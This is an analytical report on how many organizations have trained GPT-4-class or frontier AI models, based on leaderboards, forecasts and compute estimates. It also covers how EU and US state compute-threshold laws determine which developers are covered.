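Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B from scratch, but that model is probably the Nvidia entry that had 1,278 points in December 2025, just below GPT-4. Two other Nvidia entries, with 1,297 and 1,286 points, carry the Llama 3.1 licence, so they are adaptations of Meta's model. Nvidia probably earned its place in 2024 with one of these.

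The other 15 are known for training their own models: Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Anthropic, Meta, Reka AI, 01 AI, Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral, Zhipu, xAI, AI21 Labs and Tencent. With Nvidia, that makes 16 developers that train models from scratch, though some also trained on the outputs of other companies' models.

NexusFlow is the only organization on the December 2025 list that just adapts existing models, which leaves 25 developers. Ai2 also has an adapted Llama on the leaderboard, but the model that ranks it above GPT-4 is under Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence, and is probably one of its Olmo models. Ai2 is a nonprofit and the other 24 are companies, so the pattern Cottier found for GPT-3, in which a company had a part in every model, held for all but one of these developers.

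### What do the votes measure?

Arena turns people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers into scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one model:

share of votes for the higher model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

The best model in December 2025 had 1,491 points, 205 more than GPT-4, which was nearly three years old. By this formula, the newer model would win about 77% of votes against GPT-4. Arena describes its text ranking as a guide to everyday chat, and both models can answer many everyday questions well. The ranking therefore shows much smaller differences than a test of difficult coding or mathematics would.

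Arena votes also reflect style. In April 2025, Willison quoted a statement from Arena that Meta had not been clear enough that it had entered a version of Llama 4 made "to optimize for human preference." Arena then changed its rules.

Princeton's entry is the best reason to doubt that ranking above GPT-4 meant being as capable. The group took Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion parameters, and trained it further to give answers people prefer. The resulting model ranked above GPT-4 at the end of 2024, but this training is unlikely to have made it as capable at difficult tasks.

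Tests judged by a model have a similar weakness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* uses GPT-4 to compare each model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the original GPT-4. NexusFlow's Athene-V2 scored 0.716 and Nvidia's adapted Llama 0.715, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of its time, scored 0.714. A small company that adapts an open-weight model can match a leading developer on such a test without matching it in general.

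The margin of error matters less because it affects only two of the 26 organizations in December 2025. AI21 Labs and Reka AI scored one or two points above GPT-4, which is effectively a tie. The other 24 were clearly ahead, even allowing for the uncertainty in both scores.

The leaderboard also leaves out some strong developers. ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection and Aramco are on Epoch AI's list of developers above 10^25 FLOP but not on the December 2025 leaderboard. ByteDance almost certainly had a GPT-4-class model by then. Adding all four to the 25 developers gives 29, while leaving them out and removing the two developers tied with GPT-4 gives 23. A count of 23 to 29 is therefore reasonable for December 2025, although other developers may be missing from both lists.

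### Why 18 is more than twelve

Ten of the 18 organizations on the 2024 Arena list are not known to have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Twelve developers are known to have done so, and only four of them are missing from the list.

Two of the ten, NexusFlow and Princeton, needed no large training run because they started from someone else's model. Alibaba and DeepSeek trained their own models with less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold. No public evidence puts the other six (Amazon, Tencent, Cohere, Reka AI, 01 AI and AI21 Labs) above the threshold, but Amazon and Tencent have enough hardware that either could have passed it without saying so.

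Better training methods explain most of what remains. At the usual estimate of 2.8-fold a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about sixfold between March 2023 and December 2024:

2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 2.8^1.75 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek used almost exactly that much for V3, which outperformed the original GPT-4, so the real reduction was probably larger. By then, a developer could build a GPT-4-class model with well under 10^25 FLOP.

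### Forecasts of dates

Most forecasters predicted when a particular event would happen. Two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, are about how far GPT-4-class capability or compute had spread.

Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before January 1, 2025. The question opened in September 2023, when no other company had matched GPT-4, even with a closed model. It resolved Yes on July 23, 2024, more than five months before the deadline. The 108 forecasters' final estimate was 99%, but this is little evidence of foresight because the answer may have been obvious by then.

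The other question is a better test because forecasters had to predict a date. In May 2023, Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model with at least* (2023) used a threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The 14 forecasters' median was July 3, 2024, and the middle half of their distribution ran from February 29 to November 5. The question resolved on May 28, 2024, five weeks before the median.

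The event itself probably happened earlier. Zhipu released GLM-4 in January 2024 and disclosed that it had trained the model on ten trillion tokens. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, GLM-4 needed only 35 billion parameters to pass the bar:

2.1 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 10^13) = 3.5 × 10^10

The unsourced estimate for GLM-4 is 200 billion parameters. Even if that is more than five times too high, Zhipu passed the threshold in January, almost six months before the median forecast and before the middle 50% of the forecast range began. The forecast date was therefore too late, by more than the official resolution date suggests. Six months is a small error for a forecast made more than a year ahead, but this evidence comes from only 14 forecasters and one event.

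### Forecasts of numbers

Forecasts of how many developers would reach GPT-4's level are much rarer. The closest is from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. In a tweet on March 10, 2024, he predicted seven to ten GPT-4-level models that year, and modest profits "split 7-10 ways", so he seems to have expected a similar number of companies.

At the end of the year, Marcus judged all seven predictions in that tweet "pretty much right on the money" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3. He was right that GPT-4-level models would become common. But Chatbot Arena had 70 models above GPT-4, at least seven times his number, from 18 organizations, nearly twice the top of his range. He later conceded that his number was an underestimate, and said people were surprised when he predicted that such models would become widespread.

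Marcus's miss looks larger given how many companies were already near GPT-4's level. Two days before his tweet, Willison had found four rivals near that level, so with OpenAI there were five, and Marcus was in effect predicting two to five more. His forecast holds up best if "GPT-4-level" is defined by training compute, since ten or slightly more developers are known to have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024.

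Marcus gave no number for 2025. He expected American and Chinese companies to converge on broadly similar models, with some European systems reaching about the same level. The six Chinese newcomers on the leaderboard fit that forecast, but it is too vague to score properly.

Cottier made a numerical forecast in 2022, but for models at GPT-3's level rather than GPT-4's. Roughly ten developers had built one by August 2022. He reasoned that the Chinchilla rule's threefold saving would let about ten times as many afford such a model, because many more organizations have small budgets than large ones. That implied about 100 more developers by August 2024, but he cut the figure to 20 to allow for the shortage of people with the right skills.

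The lower figure was much closer. Ten of the 16 developers on the 2024 list had not publicly built a GPT-3-like model by August 2022, and Inflection brings the total to 11. The true number must be higher because models weaker than GPT-4 also count, so 20 is plausible. A figure of 100 is not plausible, because in April 2024 there were at most 167 models of any kind above 10^23 FLOP, and companies such as Google and Meta had made several each.

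Cottier's rule of thumb, that a threefold fall in cost brings tenfold more developers, also fails for GPT-4. Assuming the usual rate of decline, the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen about 17-fold by December 2025. Starting from OpenAI alone in March 2023, the rule predicts almost 400 developers by then, but the leaderboard lists 25. One reason for the difference is the skill needed to train these models, as Cottier expected. Another is that organizations could download a GPT-4-class model for free after July 2024, so most of those that could afford to train their own had little reason to.

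## Is the number of developers at the moving frontier growing?

The number of developers at the moving frontier is probably not growing. In mid-2025, five developers were training models within a factor of ten of the largest run: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). In late 2026 the same five still have the most chips, and no sixth developer is known to have trained a model within a factor of ten of the largest run.

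The number of developers that could match the largest past training runs is growing much faster than the number at the frontier, because today's hardware can do far more computation than those runs required. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

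### What it takes to match the largest run

The largest training run on record, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. At 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP per H100 per hour, that is about 840 million GPU-hours, or 350,000 H100s for 100 days. Renting them at $2 an hour would cost about $1.7 billion. To get within a factor of ten of Astra's compute, a developer would need about 35,000 H100s for the same 100 days, which would cost about $170 million.

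Published estimates put only OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Anthropic above a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Google's recent models have no reliable estimate. Meta's largest known run, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, took 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). By published estimates, the number of developers at the frontier has fallen from five to three since mid-2025. Most of that drop is due to secrecy, so the number of chips each developer uses is a better guide.

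Epoch AI has estimated this for the five in H100-equivalents. The last column of the table shows how much of its end-2025 fleet each would need to match GPT-6 Astra in 100 days.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 4.5x | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 3.8x | 22% |
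| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 5.7x | 29% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 4.0x | 35% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 3.1x | 55% |

All five had the hardware a year ago, though SpaceXAI would have had to use more than half of its chips for a single run.

### How good are these estimates?

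The figure for OpenAI is fairly solid. The company disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that power into chips using Nvidia's sales mix over time. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion is 1.64 million, 6% lower. SpaceXAI's figure is also well grounded, because SpaceX is a public company and discloses what its two large sites in Memphis contain.

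Anthropic's figure is derived from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. That estimate is questionable because it comes from a rival and is hard to reconcile with spending. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025 but supposedly had about three-quarters as much power. Still, a single Amazon campus in Indiana gave Anthropic around 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is believable.

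The figures for Google and Meta are much rougher because both companies use AI chips for many other things, including choosing which advertisements and posts to show. Google also rents chips to cloud customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets 46% of Google's working chips, with a range of 32% to 67%, and that Meta's AI lab gets about half of Meta's. It calls its assumption about Meta "pretty rough".

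Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet include any Chinese developers. Epoch AI says it started with the five American companies it knows best, though it believes they had more compute than anyone else.

### The leaders' share of the world's compute

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two, which would give the five 38% or 51% of the world's working AI compute. The 51% figure is too high because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, and Epoch AI concludes that the share was probably under half.

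The rest of the computing power goes to recommendation systems, smaller language-model developers, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. In principle, a newcomer could rent some of it.

But the leaders' share of all the chips ever sold rose from about 22% to 31% in 2025, because their combined compute grew 4.2-fold while the world's stock roughly tripled.

Spending has kept climbing since. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent in all of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. The two companies are covering a growing part of this from revenue. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). China's six leading AI firms earn about a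 tenth as much from AI as those two.

Stanford HAI's AI Index also finds that frontier systems are "increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations". OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI released 54 of the 95 notable models of 2025, though many of these were small.

### Frequent changes at the top

A small number of developers can still compete closely. GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, first place has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

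These stays are counted by model, not by company, so some of the 17 changes are probably one developer replacing its own model. The scores are also close. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from the second half of 2025, scored about 150, 150 and 147. The index usually rises 14 points a year, so a three-point gap is about two and a half months of progress.

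Frequent changes in the lead are good evidence that no company can get far ahead. But two or three strong companies with staggered release dates could produce this much turnover by themselves, so it provides almost no evidence that the group is growing.

### Newcomers with enough hardware

Amazon is the most obvious candidate for sixth place, but it mostly supplies compute to Anthropic, which is listed as the user of all three Amazon sites in Epoch AI's table of large data centers. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, but Epoch AI says it knows little about how much compute those models get.

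Several other organizations have, or will soon have, enough chips for a training run with at least a tenth of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. The table assumes that one run uses all of an organization's chips for 100 days at the H100's usual training speed.

| Site or user | H100-equivalents | 100-day run (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase (planned for December 2026) | 250,000 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 71% |
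| Alibaba's Zhangbei site | 130,000 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 37% |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 23% |
| Reflection AI, rented from SpaceX | about 46,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 13% |

These are upper limits because Alibaba also has to serve customers from its site, and Huawei's chips may well perform worse than an H100 in a long training run.

Reflection AI, a start-up, rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. At the same price per chip, Reflection would get the equivalent of about 46,000 H100s, enough to join the frontier-relative count, although nobody has reported a run of that size by Reflection.

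GPT-6 Astra is also a lenient standard, since the leaders could already train a larger model. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which could perform about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Of the four in the table, only Alibaba and the UAE site would be within a factor of ten of that.

### The Chinese developers

Chinese developers are close behind on capability, but their largest computing sites are much smaller than the largest US ones. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the gap looks likely to widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 4% of what Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have by then.

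Memory chips are the main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, these leads give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

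Large claims about Chinese training runs therefore need some care. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. Even if it is true, the run may not have used a huge amount of compute. If the model activates the same 5.5% of its parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 and was trained on as much text, training took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, around half a percent of GPT-6 Astra's total.

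### Government programmes

South Korea's government picked five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model, one of them led by LG. LG made four of the country's five notable models that year, and only the United States and China had more notable models than South Korea. India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025 and promised it about 4,000 GPUs for six months. If those were all H100s, they could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which is close to GPT-4's training compute but 2% of GPT-6 Astra's. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of developers above 10^25 FLOP includes no developers from either country.

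The Gulf states have more money, and some of it goes to the existing leaders. Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, is on the list with its own model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A much larger Gulf project, Stargate UAE, belongs to the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI expects it to reach two million H100-equivalents in early 2028 and lists OpenAI as the user. If OpenAI remains the user, this state money will expand one of the five without increasing the number of developers at the frontier.

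Elsewhere, governments have lost ground to companies. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers in 2019 and 80% in 2025. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be strong in supercomputing, now play only "marginal roles".

### Developers that stopped

A developer can drop out of the moving frontier quickly, as Inflection did. In late 2023 its largest run took about 10^25 FLOP, a fifth as much as Gemini Ultra, the largest model of the time. By February 2025, it would have needed a run 4.6 times as large as its 2023 one to stay within a factor of ten of Grok-3. Inflection never tried, because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

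01 AI, one of the Chinese developers that had passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena in 2024, chose to stop training very large models. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, announced the decision in January 2025.

None of the five leaders has stopped training frontier models, but SpaceXAI, the smallest, has lost compute to two of the largest, Anthropic and Google. Since May 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, has rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. That left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, before Google's share was subtracted in October. SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2 and has bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool and whose team now develops models with SpaceXAI.

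### Could many small participants pool their hardware?

In theory, thousands of people and small companies could train a frontier model together over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a large company splitting a training run across its own sites, which several frontier developers have already done. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could split a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites. Splitting runs this way would help the leading companies grow, but only collaboration among many small participants could add a new kind of developer.

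The main obstacle to training over the internet is communication. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each participant train alone for many steps and then send only a compressed summary of what changed.

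Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) was the largest pooled training run when it came out in March 2026. Each participant trained for 30 steps at a time, kept only the largest changes to the model, and rounded them to two bits, which shrank each update by a factor of more than 146. Anyone could join without approval. A validator tested whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain system paid for those that did.

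The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. That is an achievement for a network of strangers, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and GPT-6 Astra took about 1,900 times as much compute as this model. Each participant also needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which most hobbyists don't have.

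A much smaller run did use mostly consumer hardware. *Agora* (2026), by Pluralis Research, describes 330 contributors training an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. That took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which one company could rent for about $50,000. Renting the compute for Covenant-72B would cost around $1 million. People currently pool hardware to avoid depending on a single owner, and saving money can't be much of the reason.

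The compute used in pooled training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs has grown fivefold a year. If both rates held, a 1,900-fold gap would take about five and a half years to close. Epoch AI doubts that pooled training will catch up this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. The equipment behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would buy enough compute for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Bitcoin pays its participants very well. Splitting a run among eight participants also wastes about a third of the compute, and a network of 10,000 might need six times as much compute as a single data center.

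### Will the group stay small?

Rising cost is the simplest reason to think the number is not growing. The most expensive training run now costs about ten times what it did when GPT-4 came out, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. At rental prices, one run the size of GPT-6 Astra would cost nearly three times the roughly $600 million that a competitive follower spends on research and development in a year.

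Chips are scarce as well. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected investment for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this would not meet demand. Two of the five owners are frontier developers, and the other three have large contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, so a newcomer has to compete with established frontier developers for chips.

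It is less clear whether a newcomer could raise the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The interest rate on the $30 billion is 5.75% or less, compared with 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion. Google gives similar support for the data centers.

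Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leaders' growth. I would not extend that conclusion to a sixth developer, because it would lack Anthropic's revenue growth and might not find a supplier willing to back it financially.

The $4.5 billion of unsupported debt better indicates what such a developer would face, though the company that borrowed it had billions in sales.

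Rented compute, however, makes entry easier. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and a developer with enough money doesn't need its own data centers, as Reflection's contract shows. Open-weight models give newcomers a free starting point, but they also remove much of the reason to train a large model from scratch. State money could matter most if a government with a site like Stargate UAE reserved the chips for its own developer.

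For the next year or two, a count between five and eight seems most likely. The most likely additions are Alibaba, Amazon, Microsoft and a well-funded company that rents its compute, such as Reflection. That fits the forecasts in which the number of models trained with close to the compute of the largest run stays flat or rises slowly. After that, the leaders' demand for chips becomes the main constraint. If their compute keeps growing faster than the world's supply, newcomers will have less and less left to rent.

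## How do laws with fixed compute thresholds handle a growing count?

The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP and has no test of company size, so it covers more developers each year unless officials raise the threshold. Laws in California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 FLOP but apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test may keep the number of heavily regulated developers small even if dozens pass 10^26 FLOP.

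### What the thresholds trigger

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

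California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass the threshold during post-training. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliated companies had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

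New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two tests. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses them too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions in the three laws "materially identical".

| Law | Duties for every frontier developer | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
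|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | short report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | the same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | registration and fees; framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 |

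A safety framework explains how the developer finds and manages catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Only large frontier developers face civil fines for breaking these rules. The fines go up to $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, $3 million in the other two states. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents but don't face these fines if they fail to.

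Two federal rules used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP before the states did. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the number to Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with that much compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days, applied the same threshold to "controlled models". The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework.

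### How many developers each law covers now

There is no official count yet of the developers that the state laws cover. New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large frontier developers that register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York opened registration in November 2026, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a covered company. California has no register, but anyone can count the frameworks that developers publish.

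Four or five companies probably meet both the compute and revenue tests in the state laws today. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI have probably trained models above 10^26 FLOP, Google almost certainly has, and Meta has the hardware to do so. All five have enough revenue, in SpaceXAI's case through its parent company. Adding Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, which could have passed the compute threshold without saying so, would bring the total to eight.

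Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a similar range of five to eight companies. Its reasoning is weaker, because it also says that no model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Grok-3 had passed that threshold seven months before California's governor signed the law.

The EU count starts from the twelve developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP. Seven of them clearly serve European users: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI, Mistral and Nvidia. Z AI and Alibaba probably count too if their larger models are above the threshold, because Europeans can download their open-weight models. Inflection has stopped training at this scale, and it is unclear whether ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco offer their large models in Europe. A range of seven to twelve seems reasonable. The European Commission's *General-Purpose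 AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) referred to "a handful of companies".

### Why coverage differs from the number above the threshold

Where a developer offers its models matters most in determining whether a law covers it. Kumar and Manning point out that their forecasts include models that developers train and release only in countries such as China, which the EU would not regulate. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. This limit excludes few of the leading developers, since making a model accessible to users in one of the three states is enough for that state's law to apply, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It could exclude many later arrivals, especially those that serve one national market.

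The revenue test excludes almost nobody now but will matter more as training gets cheaper. Reflection AI, for example, probably rents enough chips for a run just above 10^26 FLOP. Doing that run would make it a frontier developer, but probably not a large one, because its revenue would be too low. A laboratory of the same size inside Amazon would count as large if it did the same run, because the test includes affiliates' revenue.

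In the EU, providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which covers every model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Kumar and Manning mention that some developers may also stay just below a threshold, or keep a model out of Europe, to avoid the obligations. Their forecasts would then be too high as estimates of how many models the laws cover.

Companies that modify someone else's model could raise the number. Kumar and Manning worried that even adding software around a model might bring a company within the scope of the EU's rules. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines made this less likely. A company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, that much compute would cost about $6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, far more than most fine-tuning.

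The state laws are narrower still. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers in New York. A draft in the Illinois General Assembly would have covered anyone who modified a frontier model and met the definition with respect to the modified version, but the later engrossed bill left this out. All three laws define a frontier developer by the compute it used itself, so a start-up that lightly adapts a 10^26 FLOP open-weight model is probably not covered.

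New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research. The New York and Illinois definitions of a "person" both list companies and other nongovernmental organizations, so a government agency that trained its own model would apparently be outside both laws.

### Fixed or moving thresholds

A regulator that keeps a fixed threshold will have more models to supervise every year, probably more than a hundred above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either supervise the larger number or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate the growth could build too little capacity to enforce the rules or burden too many developers.

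A frontier-relative threshold would avoid both problems, since Kumar and Manning expect the number of models near the largest run to stay almost constant from year to year. It would direct attention to the newest capabilities, whose risks nobody has had time to study. It would also spare smaller companies, one of the California Legislature's stated aims.

The disadvantage of a moving threshold is that a capability drops out of scope while more organizations are still gaining it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, took about 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Suppose that each year the largest training run grows by a factor of five and the compute needed to match Astra falls by a factor of three. The moving threshold in the table is a tenth of the largest run.

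| Years after Astra | Compute needed to match Astra | Moving threshold | States' fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2 | 1 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 10^26 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 10^26 |

Today the two thresholds are almost the same. In about ten months, a developer could match Astra while staying below the moving threshold, and in two years it could do so below the fixed one as well. In this example, a fixed threshold therefore keeps the capability in scope about 14 months longer, but not permanently. In the EU, DeepSeek-V3, a GPT-4-class model, is already below the threshold.

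A law would have to lower its compute threshold about threefold a year to keep covering models of a given capability, or raise it about fivefold a year to keep pace with the frontier. A regulator that thinks danger starts at a definite level of capability should lower the threshold, and will need enough staff to supervise a very large number of models.

The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that this may require another law.

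With a moving threshold, a developer also may not know whether the law covers its run. It can calculate its own compute beforehand, but it can't compare that with a tenth of a competitor's if the competitor keeps the figure secret. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures privately and announcing a new threshold once a year.

New York briefly had a compromise between the two. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original act, which covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if their compute had cost more than $100 million. A run of that size costs about $187 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If hardware prices kept falling 1.3-fold a year, a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million after about two and a half years, and the effective compute threshold would then rise 1.3-fold a year. Frontier training compute grows much faster than that, so the number of covered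 developers would still have grown.

### Who can change the thresholds

Only the EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when that is necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons. According to the Commission's 2024 explanation, an update would aim to keep singling out the most advanced models, which points to raising the threshold. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower it if the aim were instead to keep a capability in scope. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* still gives 10^25.

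In the states, officials can only recommend changes to the definitions.

| Law | Who advises the legislature | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | the office that runs the register | from January 1, 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency | January 1, 2029 |

California's department must recommend definitions that apply to models and developers "at the frontier", which suggests a moving threshold. But it must also prefer tests that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify, which favours a fixed one.

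Legislators changed the tests in 2025 and 2026, before the laws took effect, mostly to cover fewer developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that amendments raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They also replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage by regulation with the yearly recommendations. In New York, the amendment replaced a test based on compute spending with the revenue test, which narrowed the group of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

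### Efficient models below the threshold

The main objection to all these laws is that a developer can build a dangerous model without using enough compute to be covered, and distillation makes this easier.

The original RAISE Act also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, which is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour. The rule might not have covered many developers, because it applied only to those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A developer making $5 million models would have had to train 20 of them to reach that total. The 2026 version has no distillation rule.

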